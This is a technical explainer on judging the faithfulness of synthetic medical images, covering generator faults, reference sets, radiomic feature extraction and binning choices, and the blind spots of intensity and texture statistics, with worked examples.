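# How to judge whether synthetic medical images are faithful: radiomic features, expert readers and what summary statistics miss

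## Synthetic medical images and the kinds of fault they can have

A synthetic medical image is a scan or microscope picture that comes wholly or partly from a generative model rather than directly from a patient. A generative model is a neural network that learns from real images how to produce new ones like them. Researchers want synthetic images because privacy rules restrict the sharing of real ones, expert annotation costs money, and some diseases are too rare to fill a training set. Uses include extra training data, data sharing that protects patients, conversion of one scan type into another, and virtual trials of imaging technology, according to *Metrics that Matter* (Deo, Jia and colleagues, 2025). *Synthetic data in medical imaging within the EHDS*, a paper on the European Health Data Space, adds teaching and the early testing of diagnostic software.

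Synthetic images are faithful if they preserve the properties of real scans that their stated use depends on, both in each image and across the set. The systematic review *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images* describes both the quality of such images and their effect on diagnostic models as poorly evaluated.

### How the generators work

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ receives an image, sometimes a real one $x$ and sometimes a generated one, and outputs an estimate of the probability that it is real. Kelkar, Gotsis and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the ability of generative adversarial networks*, write the training problem in a form whose usual version is

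$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

Training adjusts the discriminator to raise this quantity and the generator to lower it. After training, the discriminator is no longer needed, and the generator turns each new $z$ into a new image. The formula has no term for anatomy or disease, so the generator improves only where the discriminator has detected a difference between real and generated images.

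To train a diffusion model, a fixed procedure adds random noise to a real image in many small steps until almost nothing else remains, and a network learns to reverse the steps. To make a new image, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. Many medical systems are latent diffusion models, which do this on a compressed version of the image and then expand the result to full size. Compression saves computing time, but the compressing network determines which image information remains available to the generator, as Seyfarth, Frisch and colleagues (2026) point out in *The limits of reconstruction fidelity and evaluation in medical image synthesis*. *Synthetic Cardiac MRI Image Generation using Deep Generative Models* (2026) reports that diffusion models often match real images more closely than GANs when generating from noise, while GANs have sometimes preserved structure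 better when translating one type of MRI into another.

### Three settings, and the tests each one allows

In the simplest setting, a model generates images from noise alone, so no synthetic image has a real counterpart to subtract it from. An evaluator can instead compare the synthetic set with a real set, or check single images against known anatomy. Some researchers pair each synthetic image with the most similar real one and score the pair pixel by pixel. Deo and colleagues call such adaptations heuristic and lacking in theoretical justification. This scoring would also give a perfect score to a generator that copied a patient's scan exactly.

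In the second setting, the generator receives an instruction, such as the label "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lung), the text of a radiology report, or a mask, which is a map of the pixels that belong to an organ or tumour. *Balancing Fidelity, Utility, and Privacy in Synthetic Cardiac MRI Generation* (2026), for example, describes heart scans generated from masks of the heart's anatomy. Many different scans would fit the same mask, so there is still no true counterpart to compare the image with, but an evaluator can check whether the image matches the instruction. According to *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, general-purpose multimodal models can now produce medical images from plain-language prompts, without the user training a model.

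Translation converts a real scan into another type. *Generation of multimodal realistic computational phantoms as a test-bed* describes one use, in which a hospital might turn an MRI into a CT scan to help calculate a radiotherapy dose without scanning the patient again. If the patient has had both scans, the synthetic image can be compared directly with the real one, provided the two line up. Often the developer has only two unrelated collections, one of each type. CycleGAN, a widely used method for that case, requires that an image translated to the other type and back should return to its original form. *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* (Cohen, Luck and Honari, 2018) explains that this requirement does not guarantee a correct translation, because a model can add or remove features and still encode the information needed to recover the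 original.

### What a pixel value means

Pixel values in CT are physical measurements in Hounsfield units (HU), which express how strongly tissue absorbs X-rays. Air is about −1000 HU and water is 0, so a synthetic liver with the wrong HU values is inaccurate even if it looks fine on a screen. Preparing the images can reduce this precision. In *Beyond Fidelity*, Kahaki, Webber and colleagues (2026) at the US Food and Drug Administration, who have built a scorecard for synthetic data, mapped the range from −1024 to 1024 HU onto 256 grey levels. Each level spans about 8 HU, so smaller errors can disappear.

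MRI has no such scale. The same tissue can give different numbers on different scanners or with different settings, and evaluators usually rescale the images before comparing them. *M3-Score* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and Perera, 2026) cites evidence that a standard pixel-by-pixel score depends strongly on how this is done. Chest X-rays are often rescaled too. Seyfarth and colleagues kept their CT scans in Hounsfield units but rescaled every X-ray by its own darkest and brightest pixel. After that step, no test can detect that an image was uniformly too bright.

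Tissue under the microscope gets its colour from dyes, usually haematoxylin and eosin, which turn cell nuclei blue-purple and most other material pink. The red, green and blue values the camera records depend on the dye and the slide scanner as well as on the tissue. Kahaki and colleagues normalised the colours of their slides to reduce this variation and still found a colour bias in the synthetic images.

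### The faults

Wrong overall brightness is perhaps the easiest fault to picture. In *Perceptual Evaluation of GANs and Diffusion Models for Generating X-rays*, Schuit, Parra and Besa (2025) showed three radiologists pairs of real and synthetic chest X-rays. Some of a diffusion model's images of chests without an enlarged heart were abnormally radiolucent, as if the X-rays had passed through the body too easily. For this group, the radiologists correctly identified the synthetic image in 65.9% of the cases where they made a choice, compared with 50.4% overall.

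A synthetic image can have the right average brightness but the wrong noise or texture. Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2025), in *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, trained two latent diffusion models on knee MRI. One produced noisy images and the other slightly blurry ones, and both failed to reproduce small structures. Blur is a texture fault because it makes each pixel too similar to its neighbours. Many radiomic features, which are numbers computed from an image by fixed formulas, measure how pixels relate to their neighbours.

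Impossible anatomy is harder to catch by sampling because it may affect only a small share of a large set. The outline of a breast in a mammogram should have one sharp turn, at the nipple, and any others suggest an artefact. In *Knowledge-based anomaly detection for identifying network-induced shape artifacts*, Deshpande, Rahman and colleagues (2025) found distorted outlines in two sets of synthetic mammograms. The sets had Fréchet Inception Distances (FID, a common measure of the difference between two image sets, where lower is better) of 22 and 43. Other researchers had reported values of 10 to 50 for synthetic medical images, so these scores did not indicate a problem.

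A generator can also remove signs of disease from an image or add false ones. Cohen and colleagues trained CycleGANs to translate between two types of brain MRI. Half of the source images contained tumours, and the researchers varied the share of target images that did. The model removed tumours from sick patients' images when all the targets were healthy, and added tumours to healthy patients' images when all the targets had them. The researchers call this a caricature, and real training sets are rarely so unbalanced. But the same problem can arise whenever the two collections contain different amounts of disease, because training the model to match the target collection then favours changing how much disease the images show.

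With instructed generation, the corresponding fault is a label that does not match the image. Schuit and colleagues asked the same radiologists whether images showed the finding in their label. They saw lung opacity, a hazy or white area, in only 7% of the GAN images meant to have it, 27% of the diffusion images and 42% of the real X-rays with that label. The figure for real X-rays was probably low because the study used small images of 256 by 256 pixels, so the comparison with real images is more informative than the raw percentages. Masks can also fail to match the image. In *Local Label-Informed Feature Transfer for Generating Ground-Truth Medical Images* (2026), a diffusion model meant to paint brain lesions inside a given box sometimes left a void or drew another brain structure there, so a program trained on those images would learn to mark the wrong thing.

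Other faults belong to the collection as a whole. The generator may draw some kinds of patient badly or fail to produce them at all, and the second fault is called mode collapse. *Metadata-Aware Adaptation of a Generative Foundation Model for Conditional CMR Synthesis* (2026) compared real and synthetic heart scans group by group. The average FID was 45 when patients were grouped by sex and 119 when they were grouped by disease, and results were worst for the groups with the fewest training examples. Part of that gap may be an artefact, because FID is unreliable for small groups.

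Finally, a synthetic image may be a copy of a real patient's scan from the training set. Dar and colleagues generated as many images as there were training scans and looked for near copies, including rotated and flipped ones. On average across their experiments, 37.2% of the training scans had a copy in the synthetic set, and 68.7% of the synthetic images were copies. Most of these are unlikely to be coincidences, because they set the similarity threshold so that only 5% of training scans had an equally close match among held-out real scans. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (2026) notes that generators other than diffusion models also reproduce training scans, though their poorer image quality makes the copies harder to recognise.

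### Right on average, wrong in each image

Suppose one in ten synthetic chest images showed two hearts and one in ten showed none. The average would still be one heart per image, as in real patients. An ensemble statistic, like this average, describes the whole set and can be correct even when many of the images are wrong. A per-image statistic, like the number of hearts, has to be correct in every image.

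Deshpande, Anastasio and Brooks (2021), in *A Method for Evaluating Deep Generative Models of Images*, trained two GANs on artificial pictures made of lighter and darker squares, with a prescribed spread of grey values for each kind of square. Over the whole set of generated pictures, the grey values came out well and the FID scores were low, but no picture from either GAN had the prescribed spread in its lighter squares, even under a generous tolerance.

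The opposite failure is a set of images that has normal features in the wrong proportions. In the synthetic mammograms that Deshpande and colleagues examined, large breasts were more common than among the patients in the generators' training data. A large breast is not an error, so inspecting images one at a time would not reveal that there are too many.

### Four questions that need separate answers

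Calling synthetic medical images "good" can mean at least four things: that they look real, that they are correct, that they are varied enough as a set, or that they are useful for the job.

A synthetic medical image can look real without being correct, and the reverse. In the study by Schuit and colleagues, radiologists did no better than chance overall at spotting the synthetic X-ray, yet many of the synthetic images lacked the opacity they were supposed to show. *HalluGen* (2025) shows the same problem with deliberate errors. Its altered images had an FID close to that of unaltered ones, but a measure of how well the tissue outlines overlapped fell by half in the altered regions.

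*Eyes Tell the Truth* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence for the opposite case, in which an image can be recognisably fake but still show the right disease. Sixteen radiologists, voting together, sorted real from synthetic chest X-rays with 96.7% accuracy. In an earlier session, when they had not been told that some images were synthetic, their diagnoses agreed with the original report for 59% of the synthetic images and 55% of the real ones. The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest, because there were only 30 synthetic images and a radiologist had already removed the conspicuously unrealistic ones.

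Synthetic images can look realistic individually but lack variety as a set. Nishankar and colleagues found that a diffusion model's brain scans were individually plausible, but only 38% of real scans had a synthetic one close by. Usefulness also needs its own test. Deo and colleagues ranked three types of generator by common image scores, and got a different order when they ran a segmentation program, which outlines tumours or blood vessels, on the images. They also warn that such task tests often miss a lack of variety, so a set of images can do well on them and still leave out rare patients.

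### Why the intended use comes first

Which faults matter depends on what the images are for. A constant error of 50 HU might not affect a classifier whose software rescales every scan, but it could distort a radiotherapy dose, because planning software uses HU values to estimate tissue density. Synthetic images that copy real patients defeat the purpose of a public dataset meant to protect privacy, but inside the hospital that holds the originals they mostly waste effort, since they add little to the training data.

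Wrong labels do more harm in test data than in most other uses of synthetic images. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) used synthetic X-rays to estimate how well a classifier performs on rare combinations of patient characteristics, and its estimates had 69% less error than those from a real test set with only 6 to 47 images per group. This strong result depends on the labels being right, because a correct answer on a mislabelled test image is counted as a mistake.

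Cohen and colleagues made a similar distinction in 2018. They advised against using translated scans for diagnosis without some way to verify the translation, but did not want to discourage using the same methods to produce training data. Kahaki and colleagues likewise doubt that any universal pass mark is appropriate.

A single synthetic image can be adequate for one use but not another. In *Simulating dynamic tumor contrast enhancement in breast MRI*, a model predicted how a breast scan would look after an injection of contrast agent. One patient's real scan after the injection had dark areas inside the tumour that suggested dead tissue. These areas were not clearly visible in the scan the model started from, and they were missing from the synthetic image. A radiologist could still have used the synthetic image to find the tumour, but not to check it for signs of dead tissue.

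## Choosing the reference scans and computing radiomic features

Judging synthetic images by their radiomic features requires real scans for comparison and a fixed procedure for turning each image into numbers. Mistakes in either can make a generator look better or worse than it is.

### The reference set

The reference scans should come from patients whose scans were not used to train the generator. Otherwise, a generator that copies its training images, as Dar and colleagues' generators often did, would match the reference set almost perfectly.

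The training and reference sets must come from different patients. A brain MRI consists of many slices, and neighbouring slices look nearly the same. If slice 40 is in the training set and slice 41 is in the reference set, the reference set is not independent of the training set. Rezaeijo, Chegeni and colleagues (2023) avoided this in *Within-Modality Synthesis and Novel Radiomic Evaluation of Brain MRI Scans* by setting aside all the slices from 21 of their 102 patients.

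The reference scans should also come from the same type of scanner, with the same settings, as the training data. In *Multi-institutional MRI-based radiomic pilot study to measure the variations between scanner vendors*, researchers repeated MRI scans ten times and selected the features that varied by less than 10%. With two exceptions, these features still differed significantly between scanners. A generator that faithfully reproduces one manufacturer's scans could therefore fail a comparison with another's.

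The evaluator should choose the mix of diseases, ages and body types in the reference scans based on the intended use, before looking at the synthetic images. Picking reference patients who resemble the synthetic ones would hide faults like the one Deshpande and colleagues found in synthetic mammograms, where large breasts were too common.

Even two sets of real scans never have identical features, so the evaluator randomly divides the reference patients into two groups, A and B, and measures how much they differ. This difference is the real-to-real baseline. The evaluator then compares group A with a synthetic set of the same size as B. The sizes should match because small sets differ more by chance, and some scores, including FID, depend directly on the number of images. Repeating the random division shows how much the baseline varies.

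Laslo, Wolleb and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for spatial tumor growth on MRI*, show why the baseline is needed. Their diffusion model redraws a real brain slice with a larger tumour. They extracted 1,032 features per slice, then dropped constant features and near duplicates. A large proportion of the features differed significantly even between the real training slices and the real test slices. When they passed the test slices through the model without asking for any tumour growth, 65 of the remaining features (32%) differed from the originals, and 54 of those had also differed between the two real sets. When the model enlarged the tumours, 74 features differed, including 57 that had also differed between the real sets.

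This overlap does not show that the synthetic images are faithful. A feature can differ slightly between two real sets and greatly between real and synthetic images, yet both differences can count as significant. The tests were also very sensitive, because each patient contributed many similar slices. The 111 features that did not differ between the real sets are more informative. Of these, 19 differed between the real slices and the slices with enlarged tumours, and the five clearest differences suggested that the synthetic images were smoother and less noisy than real ones. This is a plausible fault in a model that works by removing noise.

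### From an image to a list of numbers

The Image Biomarker Standardisation Initiative (IBSI) is an international group of researchers who set out to make radiomic features reproducible. Its reference manual, *Image biomarker standardisation initiative* (Zwanenburg, Leger and colleagues, 2016), describes the usual steps for computing these features.

The first preprocessing step is often resampling. A scan might have pixels 1 mm wide but slices 3 mm apart, which makes its voxels (three-dimensional pixels) elongated. Texture features compare neighbouring voxels, which should be the same distance apart in every direction. Resampling to 1 mm cubes requires estimating values between the slices, while resampling to 3 mm cubes discards detail. A common method, trilinear interpolation, computes each new value from the eight nearest old ones, which can blur fine texture. Both the real and synthetic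 scans need the same resampling, because resampling only the real ones may make them smoother than the synthetic ones for a reason unrelated to the generator.

Intensity normalisation puts images on a common scale, which raw MRI values lack. Laslo and colleagues cut off the lowest 0.5% and highest 0.5% of intensity values in each brain scan and rescaled the rest to run from 0 to 1.

Filtering the images is optional. A wavelet filter separates coarse variation in an image from fine variation, producing eight filtered copies in three dimensions. The software can compute every intensity and texture feature again on each copy, which increases the number of features from about a hundred to about a thousand.

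The evaluator then chooses a region, such as a tumour, and marks it with a mask. The evaluator can drop voxels with implausible values, for example air inside the outline of a lung tumour.

Before computing texture, the software groups the many possible intensities into a smaller number of grey levels, or bins. With a fixed bin width $w$, a voxel of intensity $x$ gets the level

$$\left\lfloor \frac{x - x_{\min}}{w} \right\rfloor + 1,$$

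where the brackets mean rounding down. If the bins start at −500 HU and are 25 HU wide, a voxel of 40 HU gets level 22. The alternative is a fixed number of bins. The software then divides the range between the darkest and brightest voxel of each region into, say, 32 equal parts, so the width of a bin changes from region to region.

### The feature families

First-order features depend only on how many pixels have each value. For $N$ pixels with intensities $x_k$, and with $p_i$ as the share of pixels in grey level $i$, PyRadiomics' *Radiomic Features*, the documentation of a widely used free program, gives these definitions:

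$$\text{mean: } \mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k x_k \qquad \text{variance: } \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k (x_k-\mu)^2$$

$$\text{skewness} = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k (x_k-\mu)^3}{\sigma^3} \qquad \text{entropy} = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Variance measures the spread of pixel intensities. Skewness is positive when a few pixels are much brighter than the rest. Entropy is zero when all pixels share one grey level and grows as they spread evenly over more levels.

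As an example, take a small image with five grey levels, a left-to-right mirror image of one in the same documentation:

$$\begin{bmatrix} 4 & 4 & 5 & 2 & 5\\ 3 & 1 & 3 & 3 & 3\\ 3 & 1 & 1 & 1 & 2\\ 3 & 2 & 2 & 2 & 4\\ 2 & 3 & 3 & 5 & 3 \end{bmatrix}$$

Its mean is 2.8, its variance 1.44, its skewness 0.25 and its entropy 2.18. Shuffling the 25 numbers would change none of these.

Texture features depend on the arrangement. A co-occurrence matrix records how often each pair of grey levels occurs side by side. If $p(i,j)$ is the share of neighbouring pairs with levels $i$ and $j$, then

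$$\text{contrast} = \sum_i \sum_j (i-j)^2\, p(i,j).$$

Contrast is the average squared difference between neighbours. The example has 20 horizontal pairs whose squared differences add up to 46, so the contrast is 46/20 = 2.3. PyRadiomics repeats the calculation in the other directions and averages the results.

Three more families look at patches of equal grey level. The four pixels of level 1 in the example show how they differ:

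| Family | What it counts | Result for the four pixels of level 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Run-length | Unbroken lines of one level in a given direction | Horizontally, one run of 1 pixel and one of 3 |
| Size-zone | Connected patches of one level, diagonals included | One zone of 4 pixels |
| Dependence | For each pixel, how many of its neighbours have the same level | One pixel has 1 such neighbour, two have 2, one has 3 |

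Each matrix yields a dozen or more features, such as the share of short runs. Noise breaks up runs and zones, and blur tends to enlarge them.

Shape features use only the mask. Sphericity, for example, is $\sqrt[3]{36\pi V^2}/A$ for a region of volume $V$ and surface area $A$. It is 1 for a ball and lower for any other shape.

### What the standard fixed and what it left open

*The ImSURE phantoms* reports that 25 research groups in the IBSI reached a consensus on how to calculate 169 features. The groups ran their own software on the same two test datasets and compared the results. One was a CT scan of a lung cancer patient, with five prescribed ways of processing it. The other was an artificial block of 5 × 4 × 4 voxels. *Benchmarking features from different radiomics toolkits / toolboxes using Image Biomarkers Standardization Initiative (2020)* explains that the block needs no grouping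 step because its grey levels are whole numbers.

For each feature, the manual gives the expected value, a tolerance and the strength of the consensus. Agreement among ten or more teams counts as very strong, and the manual gives no reference value where fewer than three agreed. The benchmark values also depend on how a feature is defined. The marked region of the artificial block has a volume of 556 mm³ if the software wraps a surface around it and 592 mm³ if it counts voxels. An evaluator who used one method for real tumours and the other for synthetic ones could find a 6% difference between identical shapes.

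The standard left the choice of settings open. Zwanenburg and colleagues found no consensus on the best interpolation method and no general reason to prefer a fixed bin width to a fixed number of bins, though they advised against a fixed bin width for raw MRI. They left noise removal outside the standard, and filters have a separate manual, *Standardised convolutional filtering for radiomics (2020)*. Two analyses can therefore follow the IBSI standard and still produce different numbers from the same scan. *Radiomics and the Image Biomarker Standardisation Initiative (IBSI)*, a review from October 2025, reports that feature values still vary with scanning, segmentation and software.

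PyRadiomics' *Customizing the Extraction* gives the default settings as a bin width of 25 with no normalisation, resampling or filters. These defaults suit CT scans in Hounsfield units better than MRI. PyRadiomics mostly follows the IBSI definitions, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* lists the exceptions. PyRadiomics places bin edges at multiples of the bin width, starting from 0, whereas the IBSI can start from the bottom of a chosen intensity range. When resampling, it aligns the corners of the old and new grids, whereas the IBSI aligns their centres. Its kurtosis, a first-order measure of how heavy the histogram's tails are, is always 3 higher than the IBSI's. Two programs may therefore compute different feature values from the same image.

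### How much features change between two real scans

In a test-retest study, researchers scan the same patient or object twice and check whether each feature keeps its value. Many use the concordance correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the two scans give identical values and falls if the values scatter or shift.

van Timmeren, Leijenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Test–Retest Data for Radiomics Feature Stability Analysis*, computed 542 features from pairs of CT scans. In 27 patients with lung cancer, scanned twice on the same scanner 15 minutes apart, 234 features had a coefficient above 0.85. In 40 patients with rectal cancer, whose routine scans were 5 to 19 days apart, only 9 did. The tumours may have changed slightly in that time. In 17 of the patients, the two scans also used different X-ray tube currents, which changes the noise. The two groups had different diseases and scan settings,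 so the study cannot separate these causes, but reference sets from ordinary hospital archives contain the same kinds of variation.

Radiomic features are often more repeatable in phantoms, which are test objects that cannot breathe or grow, than in patients. *Robustness of radiomics among photon-counting detector CT and dual-energy CT systems* found that 97.1% of features were repeatable when researchers rescanned a texture phantom, and about 86% agreed closely across three radiation doses. Such results are best read as an upper limit for patients. With other kinds of scan, features can be unstable even in phantoms. *¹⁹F MRI radiomic features*, a study of MRI that detects fluorine, found that 48.9% of 2,013 features were stable within one session and 24.9% between sessions.

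Some families of radiomic features are more repeatable than others. In *Influence of scan mode, tilt, and radiation dose on CT radiomic metrics*, 78% of first-order features had good or excellent repeatability in all trials, compared with 42% of co-occurrence features and less than 25% in the run-length, size-zone and dependence families. For kidney MRI, *The impact of uncertainty estimation on radiomic segmentation reproducibility and scan–rescan repeatability* reports that only about 33% of first-order features and 9% of texture features were repeatable with the reference masks, compared with 93% of shape features. *Stability of radiomics features in apparent diffusion coefficient maps* also found that shape features were the most stable in ovarian tumours, where 92% of them were stable, compared with 37% of unfiltered texture features. In the fluorine study, however, half of the shape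 features were stable within a session and none were stable between sessions.

In the MRI study with ten repeat scans, four features had a standard deviation of more than 40% of their mean on one scanner. Features this unstable are poor evidence against a single synthetic image, because a second real scan might differ from the first by 40% too.

Random variation between scans matters less when comparing whole sets, because it largely averages out over many patients and the real-to-real baseline already includes it. But a consistent shift, such as one caused by a different scanner, does not average out, and a baseline from a single scanner would not include it.

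A low concordance coefficient alone doesn't justify discarding a feature. The coefficient compares the change between two scans of the same patient with the spread between patients, so it can be low simply because real patients barely differ. A synthetic image far outside that narrow range would still be suspicious. Features that are sensitive to noise may be unstable between scans, but the same sensitivity can reveal an image that is too smooth. It is usually better to keep these features and check whether the synthetic set differs by more than the baseline.

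### The whole image or only the lesion

Extracting features from the whole image requires no mask and treats every image the same way. Konz, Osuala and colleagues (2024) do this for the Fréchet Radiomic Distance (FRD), a score that combines 464 features into one number. But large areas dominate the features. If a tumour covers 1% of the image and is 50 HU too bright, the average of the whole image rises by only 0.5 HU. The empty background, which is black in both real and synthetic images, also makes them look more similar. Rezaeijo and colleagues outlined the whole brain in each image, which removes the background but can still dilute an error in a small tumour.

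Extracting features from the lesion alone would show the full 50 HU, but the result would then depend on who or what drew the outline. *Inter-Observer Reproducibility of [18F]FDG PET/CT Radiomic Features in Primary Breast Carcinoma* compared features from outlines by different observers. Of 107 features, 81 had excellent agreement between observers and 6 had poor agreement, and 4 of those 6 were shape features. In the kidney study, 9% of texture features were repeatable with the reference masks, compared with 38% to 69% with the other masks the researchers tried.

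Outlining lesions is harder in synthetic images. If the generator drew the lesion from a mask, the lesion may not fill that mask. A segmentation program trained only on real scans may behave differently on synthetic ones. The evaluator should outline the lesions in both sets by the same method and check a sample of the outlines by eye.

Small lesions are also a problem for texture features. A co-occurrence matrix for 64 grey levels has 4,096 cells, and a lesion of 100 pixels leaves nearly all of them empty, so the features depend on very few pixel pairs.

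### How settings create or hide a difference

Suppose two CT regions consist of stripes one pixel wide, so that each pixel differs from its left and right neighbours. The horizontal contrast is then the squared difference between the two grey levels. With bins that start at 0 HU, the choice of width can reverse the conclusion:

| Stripes in the real scan | Stripes in the synthetic image | Contrast with 25 HU bins (real, synthetic) | Contrast with 1 HU bins (real, synthetic) |
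|---|---|---|---|
| 24 and 26 HU | 26 and 28 HU | 1, 0 | 4, 4 |
| 5 and 20 HU | 12 and 13 HU | 0, 0 | 225, 1 |

In the first row, the synthetic image has the right texture and is only 2 HU too bright, but the wide bins create a texture difference because 24 and 26 fall on opposite sides of a bin edge, while 26 and 28 do not. In the second row, the synthetic image has lost almost all its texture, but the loss does not show with wide bins. Real tissue is less regular, so edge effects partly cancel, but the risk remains wherever the differences of interest are smaller than a bin.

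The default bin width of 25 fails much worse on images that run from 0 to 1. Every pixel falls into the first bin, so entropy and contrast are zero for every image, real or synthetic, and the two sets seem to agree perfectly. Scaling to this range is common in work on generators, and both Laslo and colleagues and Konz and colleagues did it. PyRadiomics' developers try to choose a width that produces between 30 and 130 bins, which on a 0-to-1 scale means roughly 0.01 to 0.03.

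A fixed number of bins avoids this problem but can hide a loss of contrast. If a real region has values from 0 to 100 and every value in its synthetic copy is ten times smaller, using ten bins for each region gives both the same grey levels and therefore the same texture features, although the synthetic region is almost flat. This method is also sensitive to single bright pixels. If the values run from 0 to 100 HU and there are 20 bins, each bin is 5 HU wide and a 20 HU step between neighbours spans four levels. One metal fragment of 1,000 HU widens the bins to 50 HU, and the same step then spans at most one level. If only the real scans contain such fragments, the surrounding tissue will also seem to differ in texture.

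Normalisation involves a similar trade-off. Rescaling each MRI to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 removes meaningless differences between scanners, but it also hides errors in overall brightness and contrast. Seyfarth and colleagues' rescaling of X-rays also hid brightness errors. Using a single scale for all images keeps brightness errors visible, but it also keeps the differences between scanners.

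Published settings are not always clear enough to repeat. Rezaeijo and colleagues list "Bins = 20" among their parameters but also say they used a fixed bin width. For intensities from 0 to 1,000, that could mean 20 bins, each 50 units wide, or about 50 bins, each 20 units wide. An evaluator can guard against such problems by fixing the settings before the comparison, publishing the parameter file, and repeating the analysis with a second reasonable bin width. A difference that appears at only one width may come from the binning.

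## What intensity and texture statistics cannot see

Radiomic features miss some faults however an evaluator bins the grey levels, because the formulas discard the information that would reveal those faults. First-order features discard all pixel positions. Texture features depend on which grey levels lie near each other, but hardly at all on where in the image they lie.

### Shuffling the pixels

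Take an image of $N$ pixels with intensities $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and shuffle them. The pixel now at position $k$ came from some position $\pi(k)$, so its intensity is $x_{\pi(k)}$. Every original pixel appears exactly once in the shuffled image. For any function $f$, therefore,

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N} f(x_{\pi(k)}) = \sum_{k=1}^{N} f(x_k),$$

because both sides add up the same numbers in a different order.

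Setting $f(x) = x$ shows that shuffling the pixels leaves the mean $\mu$ unchanged. Setting $f(x) = (x-\mu)^2$ shows the same for the variance, and $f(x) = (x-\mu)^3$ for the skewness. For entropy, let $f(x)$ be 1 if $x$ belongs to grey level $i$ and 0 otherwise. The sum is then the number of pixels in that level, so shuffling preserves the histogram and therefore the entropy. The median, percentiles and extremes also stay the same, because they depend only on the sorted list of values. The proof also holds for a marked region if its pixels are shuffled only within it.

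Two images of 4 by 4 pixels show how much this leaves open:

$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 0&0&1&1\\ 0&0&1&1\\ 0&0&1&1\\ 0&0&1&1 \end{bmatrix} \qquad B = \begin{bmatrix} 0&1&0&1\\ 1&0&1&0\\ 0&1&0&1\\ 1&0&1&0 \end{bmatrix}$$

Both images contain eight 0s and eight 1s, so both have a mean of 0.5, a variance of 0.25 and an entropy of 1 bit. There are 12,870 ways to arrange these pixels on the grid, and every first-order feature has the same value for all of them.

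Co-occurrence contrast, the average squared difference between neighbours, does distinguish $A$ from $B$. Each row of $A$ has three pairs of neighbours, and only the middle pair differs, so the horizontal contrast is 1/3. In $B$ every horizontal pair differs, so the contrast is 1. Averaging over the horizontal, vertical and two diagonal directions narrows the gap, giving 1/4 for $A$ and 1/2 for $B$, because diagonal neighbours in a checkerboard are equal.

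The contrast also depends on the distance between the compared pixels. At two steps apart, every horizontal pair in $A$ differs and none in $B$ does, so the contrast becomes 1 for $A$ and 0 for $B$. Evaluators often compare only adjacent pixels, so they may miss coarser faults, such as faint blotches ten pixels wide.

### A heart on the wrong side

Suppose a generator produces a chest X-ray that is correct except that left and right are swapped, so the heart points to the patient's right. This could happen if the developer flipped training images at random, a common way to enlarge the training set.

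Mirroring an image left to right only rearranges its pixels, so every first-order feature stays the same. Horizontal neighbors remain neighbors but in the opposite order. Radiomics software usually counts each pair in both orders, so the horizontal co-occurrence matrix does not change. The vertical matrix does not change either, because vertical pairs stay vertical. Pairs along one diagonal move to the other, so the two diagonal matrices swap and the average over all directions stays the same. In the five-level example used earlier, horizontal contrast is still 2.3 after mirroring.

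The same argument applies to runs, zones and dependence counts. A mirrored mask also has the same volume, surface area and sphericity as the original. An asymmetric wavelet filter can introduce small differences, but they would not indicate anything about the heart.

Texture values are averaged over directions because a tumour has no natural top or bottom, and its values should not depend on how the patient lay in the scanner. As a result, vertical and horizontal stripes get the same score. Dropping the average would expose some mirrored images, but not an image turned upside down. A half-turn reverses the order of each pair but keeps its distance and direction, so all the pair counts match at every distance.

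Moving a structure to the wrong place is almost as hard to detect. In a 512 by 512 pixel image, swapping a 20 by 20 pixel patch that contains a lung nodule with a patch of the same size from the shoulder leaves the histogram unchanged. Only the pairs of horizontally adjacent pixels that cross the left or right edge of a patch change, which is 80 of 261,632 pairs, or 0.03%.

*Assessing the capacity of a denoising diffusion probabilistic model* (Deshpande, Özbey and colleagues, 2023) gives other examples of properties an image has to get right, including the number of ribs and the relative size and location of organs. Checking these requires anatomical measurements. For the mirrored chest, a program could outline the heart and compute the fraction of it that lies left of the midline, normally about two thirds.

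### Textures that differ although their pairs agree

Vision researchers first asked whether pairs of pixels are enough to describe a texture. In 1962 Béla Julesz of Bell Laboratories conjectured that people cannot tell two textures apart at a glance if the textures have the same second-order statistics, which means that each pair of grey levels occurs equally often in both, at every distance and in every direction. If the conjecture were true, co-occurrence matrices at enough distances would capture every texture difference that people see at a glance.

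Julesz helped to refute it. In 1978 Terry Caelli and Julesz published dot patterns with equal second-order statistics that viewers could easily tell apart. That same year Julesz, Edgar Gilbert and Jonathan Victor published textures that look different even though their statistics match up to triples of pixels.

You can build one such texture by tossing a coin for every row and every column of an image, then making each pixel white if its row's coin and its column's coin differ, and black if they match. Any two pixels have at least one coin that affects only one of them, so the colour of one gives no information about the other. Similarly, the colours of any two pixels give no information about the colour of a third. But the four corners of a rectangle are not independent, because each coin involved affects two corners, so the number of white corners is always even.

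If each pixel instead gets its own coin flip, the image looks like static on an untuned television. The row-and-column image looks like plaid, because each row is either a copy of the first row or its negative. Yet both kinds of image have the same average co-occurrence matrix, with a horizontal contrast of 1/2 if black is 0 and white is 1. Run lengths also agree on average, since the pixels along any straight line are independent in both.

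Two other checks would separate them. The first uses dependence features, which count how many of a pixel's neighbours share its grey level and so involve up to nine pixels at once. A pixel matches all eight of its neighbours with probability 1/16 in the plaid and 1/256 in the static. The second measures how much contrast varies between images, which an evaluator who compared only the averages would miss. Contrast varies more between plaid images because all the rows change colour at the same places. For images of 256 by 256 pixels, the standard deviation of the horizontal contrast is about 0.031 for plaid and 0.002 for static.

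Plaid is an extreme example that nobody expects in a CT scan, but many structures in the body, such as the closed wall of a blood vessel, are also arrangements of many pixels. A small gap in the wall changes few pixel pairs, so it makes sense to include the size-zone and dependence families in a comparison, even though they were among the least repeatable in the CT study of scan mode, tilt and dose.

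### A tumour signature that survived shuffling

The limits above follow from the formulas. Experiments on real tumours have also shown that a feature classed as texture may mostly measure size.

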